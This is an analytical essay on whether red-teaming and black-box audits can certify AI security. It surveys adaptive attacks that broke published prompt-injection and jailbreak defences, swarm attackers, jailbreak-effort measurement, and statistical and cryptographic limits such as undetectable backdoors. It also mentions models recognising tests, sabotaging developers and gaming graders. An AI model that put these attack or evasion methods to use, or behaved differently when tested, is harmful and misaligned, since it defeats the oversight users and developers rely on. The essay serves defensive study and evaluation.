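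GPT-5.2 seldom classed replayed conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate runs of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classed only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and its rate for replayed ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that. Realistic inputs may therefore let a tester avoid much of the evaluation awareness that Apollo Research wants to study by editing the model's reasoning or its activations. But she can replay only situations that users have already been in. To learn how a model behaves when it has a chance to sabotage its developer, she will probably have to invent the scene, and the model may recognise it as a test.

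Models that work with tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. When the simulator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

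An outside auditor has neither those records nor ChatGPT's logs. Williams and colleagues therefore tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which is useful to an auditor with nothing else. But the more accurate forecasts relied on usage logs, which are outside-the-box information that an auditor can't get through the interface.

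Williams and colleagues also say their method can miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million replayed ones. They designed their search for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 to catch anything more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the search finds everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They recommend keeping traditional tests for rare risks.

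Replaying old conversations is also a limited test of security. Some of them probably include attacks, but the attackers wrote those for an older model, and the replay ends after one reply. A real attacker would read the new model's refusal, change the wording and try again. The forecast rate of help with violent wrongdoing matched the real rate, 15.9 per 100,000 replies, but a person with a working jailbreak might get such help every time they ask.

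### Whether an output is a fact

Supporters of interface testing can also argue that outputs are easier to interpret than anything an auditor finds inside a model. If a chatbot writes working instructions for a nerve agent, the auditor has seen the harmful behaviour directly. If a probe instead detects the concept of a nerve agent in the model's activations, it remains unclear whether the model would ever use it. Cen and Alur similarly write that an auditor can definitively attribute black-box evidence to the system, while other evidence is less conclusive.

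This argument is a good one when an auditor has found failures. A regulator can show the developer a transcript and ask for a fix, and the developer can't dismiss the transcript as a misreading of the activations. The argument is much weaker when the auditor has found no failures, because her conclusions about untested inputs depend on assumptions, just as conclusions from a probe do.

Some outputs are also hard to classify from the reply alone, because a deceptive statement and a mistake can look identical. Williams and colleagues count a false statement as a "fabricated fact" only if the chain of thought shows that the model recognised it as false. Outsiders usually can't see the raw chain of thought, so the researchers repeated the WildChat test without showing it to the graders. The average error for the behaviours that depend on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that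 could be due to chance. The missing reasoning may matter less than expected for estimating rates, but it would still matter to an auditor deciding whether a particular reply was deceptive.

### Whether auditors should see what attackers see

The argument most directly relevant to security is that most people who attack a closed model have only an account. To find out whether they can get instructions for a nerve agent, an auditor should therefore try what they would try, on the system they would face. That system includes the filter in front of the model. Although the filter hides what the model would do alone, which was an objection to interface testing in the previous section, including it is an advantage here because attackers have to get past it too. Google likewise recommends that regulators review complex AI systems as a whole rather than one component at a time.

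On this view, some white-box findings are a distraction. An auditor might produce a harmful reply by altering the model's activations in a way that no message could, or by fine-tuning it when no customer can. The developer could spend months on a weakness that nobody outside the company can exploit, while an ordinary jailbreak still works. Black-box attacks on language models can also compete with white-box ones, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

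Their claim that white-box audits still find more problems in such systems is plausible, because an auditor is less likely to succeed than attackers with the same access. The auditor may have a few weeks and a small team, while there may be thousands of attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale and copy any jailbreak that one of them finds. The auditor has to anticipate all of them. Gradients can speed up the auditor's search and partly make up for the difference in numbers, but how much they help is an empirical question.

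A developer can also help a tester without showing her the model's weights. It could give her free queries, promise not to ban her account, or let her test the model with its filters switched off. Attackers get none of this help, but she needs it because they outnumber her. Supporters of interface testing can accept this and still argue that she doesn't need to see the model's internals, but not that she should have only the access attackers have.

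Attackers may also gain access that they didn't have during the audit. Casper and colleagues mention Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked, and Llama 2, a language model that Meta released for anyone to download. People can fine-tune such models and run them without the developer's filters. If a developer plans to publish the weights, an audit through the interface tests for the wrong kind of attack.

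For a closed model, the auditor can state in her certificate that it covers only attacks by people with ordinary accounts, and only while the weights stay secret. That is an honest claim, but keeping the weights secret depends on the company's computers and staff, and she can't check their security by prompting the model. If the weights leak, the certificate no longer covers attacks by the people who have them, and the developer can't take the copies back.

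## The case that no amount of red-teaming certifies security

Certifying a model as secure, even only against people with ordinary accounts, means promising that none of them will break it. Suppose an auditor spends a month trying to get nerve-agent instructions out of a chatbot and fails. The chatbot may be hard to break, but she may also have chosen the wrong methods, run out of time or lacked the skill. Her transcripts can't show how much of the failure was due to the chatbot's defences and how much to her own limits. Giving her the weights would let her try more methods, but if those failed too, the same doubt would remain.

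Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. A tester can at most try as hard as possible and "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Several of the 14 researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would benefit from security certificates.

### What cryptographers mean by "secure"

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak sooner or later, and an army can replace a key far more easily than a whole cipher. Security researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle much more widely, assuming that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. An auditor who doesn't know how a chatbot's filters work is weaker than that attacker,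 so Nasr and colleagues want human red-teamers to receive details of every defence in the system. This is a reason to give auditors outside-the-box access, even for people who don't expect the testing to produce a certificate.

Cryptographers also define security over all attackers within stated limits, whether or not anyone has met them:

for every attacker A in the class K: P(A breaks the system) ≤ ε

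K typically contains every attacker whose computing effort grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key, and ε is a number too small to matter. The limit is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A red team can only estimate the probability for the attackers it tries, and the rest of K remains untested however many it adds. Cryptographers deal with the rest by proof. They show that anyone who broke the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, such as factoring very large numbers. (Mathematical certificates of robustness attempt something similar for AI models.)

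The comparison with factoring hurts the case for red-teaming less than it seems to, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers believe it is because capable people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed, so cryptography also rests partly on failed attacks. But the factoring problem fits in one sentence, never changes, and is open to anyone, whereas a developer may replace a chatbot's weights and filters within months. The claim that no amount of red-teaming can certify security is therefore too strong in principle, though no audit could come close to the number of failed attacks that persuades cryptographers.

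### Breaking twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences published by other researchers and companies. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The original evaluations mostly reported attack success rates near zero. They used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic attack programs that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

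The new attacks all repeatedly refined the most promising inputs, as red-teaming programs usually do. The researchers did this in four ways. The first used gradients, but only on one defence because gradient methods are still unreliable on text. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. It read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, then learned from its successes and failures. In the third, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a contest for human attackers.

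The table gives the best result from an automated attack. Where the researchers tried a defence on several models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How the defence works | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
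| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
| | MELON | 89% |

Adding instructions to the prompt did not measurably change which types of attack worked. Training on known attacks did little against new ones. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but it let through 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. The filters missed injections that looked like ordinary office messages, and they also blocked legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks with no defence, but 39 per cent with either the Protect AI or the PIGuard filter.

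Attacks on the MELON defence show why Kerckhoffs's principle matters. MELON runs the model a second time on a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. Against a Llama model with this defence, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacking program had no information about MELON, and 95 per cent of the time when it had details of how MELON worked.

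High success rates from automated attacks need checking, because a program rewarded for a high score may find a way to get one without breaking the defense. In tests of StruQ, the attacking program learned to raise its score through repetition alone. Nasr and colleagues say they checked every attack by hand to rule out such cases. They also warn against relying on AI graders, which an attack can fool just as it fools the model. In the contest, software decided whether an attack had worked, and human judges reviewed disputed results.

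More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent. The human result pools the successes of a large crowd. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0 and 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A developer who saw only those averages might think the defence had worked, although the attackers needed only one success.

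These results refute the original claims about the 12 defences, but they don't show that every defence will fail. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, whichever defence it had. With Spotlighting, the search attack succeeded against it only 47 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise this figure, but they haven't shown that it would. They also tested the defences mostly one at a time, while developers of leading models combine several.

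### Defences and attackers in 2026

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences should combine detection signals that work in unrelated ways, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once. That should be harder, since fewer inputs will get past every filter than past any one of them. But an attacker needs only one such input, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails.

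Later tests of seven published defences on a small open model, reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found the same gap: a defence that did well against fixed attacks could fail once an attacker optimised against it. Some researchers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and tests it with an adaptive attack program. In most configurations the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, since they may only show that the program never began to learn.

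A November 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes some of Nasr's co-authors, notes that human attackers in a public contest had nearly stopped finding injections that worked on recent Gemini models. To find out whether the problem was solved, the team built 100 scenarios in which an AI assistant reads text planted by an attacker. The attacker wins if the assistant takes a particular action unrelated to the user's request. The attacker is a swarm of 16 copies of a language model, which share notes and build on each other's best attempts.

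The researchers then changed which model powered the swarm. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the model under attack withstood the first 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
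| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

If Kurakin and colleagues had used only the three weaker attackers, they could have reported a perfect score for Gemini 4 Argon after tens of thousands of failed attempts. Against the same defence, the stronger attacker broke the model in 13 of the 100 scenarios, and in 34 when it could use its full budget of 320 attempts.

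The experiment probably overstates the danger to Google's customers. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's usual protections, and most of the actions they tried to trigger were harmless, so the model was less likely to detect an attack. In a smaller test with the protections on, a different attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, though it had only 25 queries for each. The main result is that a perfect score against one set of attackers did not predict the score against the next, and this doesn't depend on how realistic the scenarios were.

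OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against attacks that people design for it.

### What counted as red-teaming

To judge how strongly a failed attack supports a claim of security, a reader has to know who attacked, for how long and with what access. In 2024 developers often didn't disclose this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It also examined the US presidential order on AI, which mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition doesn't specify which flaws matter, who should look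 for them or what should happen when they find one.

The six exercises had little in common. Some consisted of a single round, while in others the team used early results to decide what to test next. One looked for risks to national security, but others had aims as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. The testers were invited experts, members of the public or other language models. Crowds of testers with limited time tended to return to attacks that easily produced bad outputs, so the harder kinds of attack may have received no attention. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three cases, and in one of those they released all 38,961 attacks. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers, but not the resources expert teams had used.

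Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They accept that red-teaming can be useful, and that companies may do more of it than they publish. They propose a list of questions for red teams to answer, including whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker.

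Practice has since become more standardised in places. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI released a minimum standard based on attacks that are already public (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A model that fails can be broken with known techniques, but FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure.

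Developers have been working on how to grade the jailbreaks people find. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic later published an early draft of a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a similar framework for cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A shared scale would help people compare successful attacks, but it would not show how much effort has to fail before they can trust a model.

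Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that government safety institutes in different countries also used different assessments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of a common standard.

### Measuring what an attack costs

Defenders of red-teaming can try to measure how much skill and time an attack takes instead of proving that no attack exists. Locks and safes are useful even though an expert can open them, because most thieves lack the skill or the time. Likewise, a model that takes a week to jailbreak is safer than one that takes ten minutes.

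The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, the experts broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. An attack success rate of 100 per cent for both models would not show this difference.

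The Institute attributes the improvement mainly to the effort developers put into their safeguards, rather than to more capable models. It found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Protection was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, compared five hours for requests about biological weapons with ten minutes for other harmful content.

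The most recent expert time reported in the press is from 2026, when the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. Six hours for cybersecurity and seven for biology don't form a trend, because the requests and safeguards were different.

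The time an expert spends attacking a model is also limited evidence of how hard it is to break. If she succeeds after seven hours, the easiest attack takes at most seven hours of work by someone with her skill and access. If she gives up after a hundred hours, somebody with a better idea could still break the model in ten minutes. A developer who wants to claim that a model is hard to break needs a lower limit on the effort required, and failed attacks don't firmly establish one.

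The figure also depends on how much access the testers had. When the Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to unreleased prototypes, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. An ordinary user would have none of this and might need much longer to find the same attack.

Red teams can get very different results, as two did with GPT-5.6. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch, some within hours, according to the security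 company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's report on the model. The Institute had extensive grey-box access, and OpenAI may have fixed what it found before FAR.AI began. Even so, FAR.AI's spending shows only what one failed search cost, not what a different search would cost.

Skill made a large difference in FAR.AI's own tests. Of 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 attacks that experts guided.

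The effort needed for an attack can also fall quickly. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend seven hours on it, but anyone they send it to can use it at once. If an attack takes effort C to find and N people use it, the average effort per person is C/N. Developers can limit N by finding and blocking the jailbreak quickly. OpenAI says it reproduces and fixes reported jailbreaks, then tests the model again. Better attacking models reduce C, as the Gemini experiment showed. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. Developers therefore have to date their measurements of attack effort and keep repeating them.

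### Putting the cost into a safety case

Companies in other dangerous industries use *safety cases*, structured arguments that lead from evidence to a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. The UK Institute published an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. For the chatbot and the nerve agent, a developer might argue as follows:

1. Skilled red-teamers with more access than the public needed about a week to find a universal jailbreak.
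2. Most people who want a nerve agent have less skill, and the developer bans many of them before they succeed.
3. When somebody publishes a jailbreak, the developer blocks it within two days.
4. Few people will therefore get working instructions, and the expected harm is below a stated limit.

Finding a jailbreak does not necessarily refute this argument, because its conclusion is about the rate at which people succeed and allows for some jailbreaks. The developer can support such a conclusion with imperfect evidence and revise it as new evidence arrives. Critics can also challenge each step separately, for example by questioning the red-teamers' skill or finding a jailbreak that stayed online for a month.

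The first step is still the weak one, because a week's work by one team doesn't show that nobody could do it in an hour. The developer can allow for this by assuming in the rest of the argument that an attack takes much less effort. That is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of people who succeed, but less reassuring for a nerve agent, where one success might kill thousands. A safety case can justify releasing a model, but it does not certify that the model is secure in the sense used here.

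### Limiting what an attack can do

Red-teaming looks less important if a successful attack on the model can't do much damage. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an adaptive attacker ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences, trying to make models reveal secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one arrangement that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary software to check each reply before the user saw it.

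By the reasoning above, 15,000 failed attacks don't certify the software either. The better reasons to trust it are that an attacker can't persuade it of anything and that people can read its code and work out what it will block. But the task suited software, which can search a reply for a known password far more easily than it can recognise every possible description of how to make a poison.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI assistants that use tools, in a design called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob the file he asked for in his last email. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads both the request and the email and chooses what actions to take, so a sentence hidden in the email can change those actions. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds Bob's last email, extracts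 the name of the file, and sends him the file. A second model reads the email and extracts the name, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks before every action that the rules allow the data to go where the program is sending it.

Nothing in the email can add a step to the program, because the first model finished writing it before anyone opened the email. This guarantee covers every possible email, including those no red team has tried and those that completely fool the second model, provided that the software works as intended. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their automated tests because this guarantee meant the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

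The protection makes the assistant less useful. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77 per cent of tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an assistant without it. Some jobs don't fit the design at all. If the user says "do whatever Bob's email asks", the assistant can't plan the steps before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues also say that such designs suit a limited set of tasks.

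The protection also has gaps. A malicious email can still supply the wrong file name, which the rules then have to catch. It can also contain false information, which the assistant will repeat if the user asks for a summary. Somebody has to write the rules, and users who must approve too many actions may stop reading what they approve. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attacks on these weak points, including forged labels about where data came from and messages that persuade the user to approve an action. It reported in June 2026 that nobody yet knew whether such defences would hold against a strong adaptive attacker.

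In a small but encouraging test, *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combined a proven limit on what untrusted text can authorise with a second defence supported only by test results. Adaptive attackers tried 12 times to get past the proven limit and failed each time. The second defence had stopped 94 per cent of fixed attacks but was slightly weaker against adaptive ones. Twelve failed attacks would be weak evidence of security by themselves, but here the evidence for the limit is the proof, and the attacks only check whether the software matches it.

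Designs like CaMeL can therefore support the right kind of certificate, one guaranteeing that nothing in an email can make the assistant take a step outside the user's plan. The certificate applies to the whole system and would stay valid even if the model inside it were easy to fool. It doesn't help with the nerve agent example, because the attacker there is the user, whose requests CaMeL trusts, and the harm is in the text of the reply. In that case the developer still depends on the model or a filter to recognise a dangerous answer.

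## What a finite number of queries can prove

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He allowed exceptions in the same essay. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function accepts only a limited set of inputs, a tester can try them all. In principle this applies to a chatbot, since the number of messages of a given length is finite. But nobody can try all 10^94 messages of twenty tokens, and because the model picks its words partly at random, one safe reply to each would not prove that its other replies would be safe. An auditor therefore has to generalize from the messages she sent to those she didn't, and what she can prove depends on her assumptions.

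### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose she draws n requests at random from ordinary use, sends each one once and finds no failure. Let r be the true failure rate, which is the average of p(x) over ordinary use. The chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − r)^n

The larger r is, the less likely this result becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, she sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for r:

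r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a tester sees no failures in n independent, randomly drawn queries, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

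After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion conversations with one request each would produce a million failures. The 10,000 refusals in the nerve-agent example lower that figure only to 300,000. The auditor would need three billion clean tests to show that she should expect no more than one failure in a billion conversations. The true rate may be far below her limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

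Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical equipment in an airliner should fail catastrophically less than once in 10^9 hours. This is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after seeing it run for t0 hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

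t0 / (t0 + t)

If a system has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will last as long again. A tester who wants an even chance of 10^9 hours without a failure must therefore already have watched the system run for 10^9 hours, which is more than 100,000 years, without seeing it fail. By the same formula, with requests in place of hours, a chatbot that has passed 3,000 tests has about three chances in a million of handling the next billion requests without failing.

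An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can conclude more, but most of her confidence then comes from that reason and not from the tests. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to expect a million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 hours must already expect about a million hours before she starts.

One possible reason is the developer's record. If n earlier products made in the same way all met their target, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, which is far too low for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that. The argument is even weaker for chatbot developers, because nearly all their earlier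 models were jailbroken.

Fixing the failures that testers find helps less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only with another long run without failures. An AI developer who retrains a model after every jailbreak has the same problem, because the earlier clean tests were run on a different model.

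Computing has since become much cheaper, so an auditor can now run far more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has moved the limits, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of checking the answers are trustworthy. In large tests of chatbots, another language model usually grades the replies. If the grader recognises only a share s of the harmful ones, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), so a grader that misses half of them doubles it. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate. That limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and how confident they need to be.

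### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The 3/n bound holds only for requests drawn from the population the auditor sampled, and an attacker does not choose requests at random. Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 messages uniformly at random from the 10^94 possible twenty-token messages, and the chatbot handles them all safely. She can conclude that probably fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible messages would cause a failure. An attacker needs to find only one such message, and there could still be almost 10^91 of them.

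She could instead draw her sample from real attacks, perhaps from the logs of a hacking contest. The bound would then apply to the share of such attacks that succeed, as long as attackers kept behaving as they did in the contest. But attackers abandon methods that fail and copy those that work, so her sample would soon stop representing the attacks they use.

Engineers in other fields can sometimes test for the worst case directly. If a steel cable holds twice the load it will ever carry, they can trust it with the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this reasoning fails for software. A particular combination of events causes a software failure, even if each event is mild, and there is often no single kind of stress to increase. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses the most alarming request an auditor can write may still answer a polite one in a rare language.

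### A theorem about hidden triggers

In a February 2026 preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava tries to put exact limits on black-box testing. The paper considers models that behave exactly like safe ones on most inputs but do harm on certain trigger inputs, which turn on a hidden switch. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the inputs in testing but at least a larger share δ of those in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested in almost no snow but is driven through snow on nearly every trip. L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

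A *passive* tester draws m inputs at random from the test population. With probability (1 − ε)^m she meets no trigger, and then the safe and the unsafe model have given her the same replies. Srivastava proves that, whatever method she uses to estimate the risk in use, her expected error for at least one of the two models will be no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, the tester runs 1,000 tests, half of all inputs in use are triggers, and L is 1. She then has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no trigger, and the formula gives an error of 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This is large, because the risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one. The formula is also cautious, and a simple argument gives a figure twice as large. If she sees no trigger and reports a risk of g, her errors for the two models are g and 0.5 − g, which average 0.25.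 Multiplying by 0.905 gives about 0.23.

The bound shrinks quickly as she runs more tests. After 30,000 tests, she has a 95 per cent chance of having encountered a trigger, as the 3/n rule implies, and the bound has fallen to about 0.006. A program can easily send 30,000 requests. She can also make triggers more common in her tests by choosing inputs that resemble real use, as OpenAI's researchers did when they replayed users' conversations. The result for passive testers is therefore a good reason to distrust small or unrepresentative samples, but it does not show that testing through the interface must fail.

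Red-teamers are *adaptive* testers, who choose each query in the light of earlier replies. Srivastava's bound for them is much weaker:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than the bound for passive testers. To keep the tester from finding the triggers, Srivastava scatters them at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same chance ε of hitting one. But users then hit them at the same rate on average, so a model that escapes detection does very little harm in ordinary use, as Srivastava acknowledges.

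The construction is worrying for a security audit even though the error is small. A tester who makes 1,000 queries has at most a 10 per cent chance of finding a trigger, while an attacker who knows one can use it every time. The theorem doesn't capture this risk because it measures average harm in use, not the largest value of p(x).

Srivastava's strongest result describes a model that practically never misbehaves in tests but always does in use. The result relies on a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Every input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the key can work out the matching second part for any first part, while a tester without the key would have to guess it.

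As with factoring, nobody has proved that reversing such a function is hard. The result also assumes that the tester can't calculate the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise she could choose a second part, calculate the first from it and send the pair. An auditor with the weights might be able to recover the function from them, so deeper access could help. Somebody with the key also has to prepare the users' inputs, so the result describes a dishonest provider much better than an honest developer whose model has an unknown flaw.

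Srivastava then argues that a white-box tester can overcome these limits. She has a probe that reads the state of the hidden switch from the model's internals, though Srivastava assumes the probe's accuracy without showing how anyone would build it. She may also sample the inputs the model receives in use, which black-box testers in the preprint may not do. Access to these inputs matters more than the probe. Suppose she wants to know the risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and her probe is right 90 per cent of the time for both positions of the switch. Srivastava's guarantee then requires about 62,000 samples from use and as many from testing. A black-box tester with a sample of inputs from use could send them to the model and average the harm in the replies. She would need only about 740 inputs for the same assurance, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava's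 own proof uses.

Partway through, the proof of the white-box result also replaces a sample size that was too small. The preprint does make precise the sound point that a tester can be badly wrong if her inputs differ from those the model will receive in use. It doesn't show that access to the weights solves this problem, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary models contain such switches.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

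Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer could build in a backdoor that testers can't find. Their proofs concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications, then tries it on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it secretly sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier always approves the loan. Ordinary applications practically never contain the right combination of details, so random checks will not reveal the backdoor.

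One backdoor construction defeats black-box testing and works with any classifier. It uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Otherwise, the classifier decides as it would without the backdoor. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, and a secure signature scheme makes forgery infeasible for anyone with realistic computing power.

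Seeing the weights would help her only in part. She might spot the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide from someone who can inspect the classifier. She could then tell the bank about the backdoor, but she could not demonstrate it by producing an application that triggers it, because the classifier contains only the public key. Seeing applications that the company had altered for other customers would not let her alter a new one.

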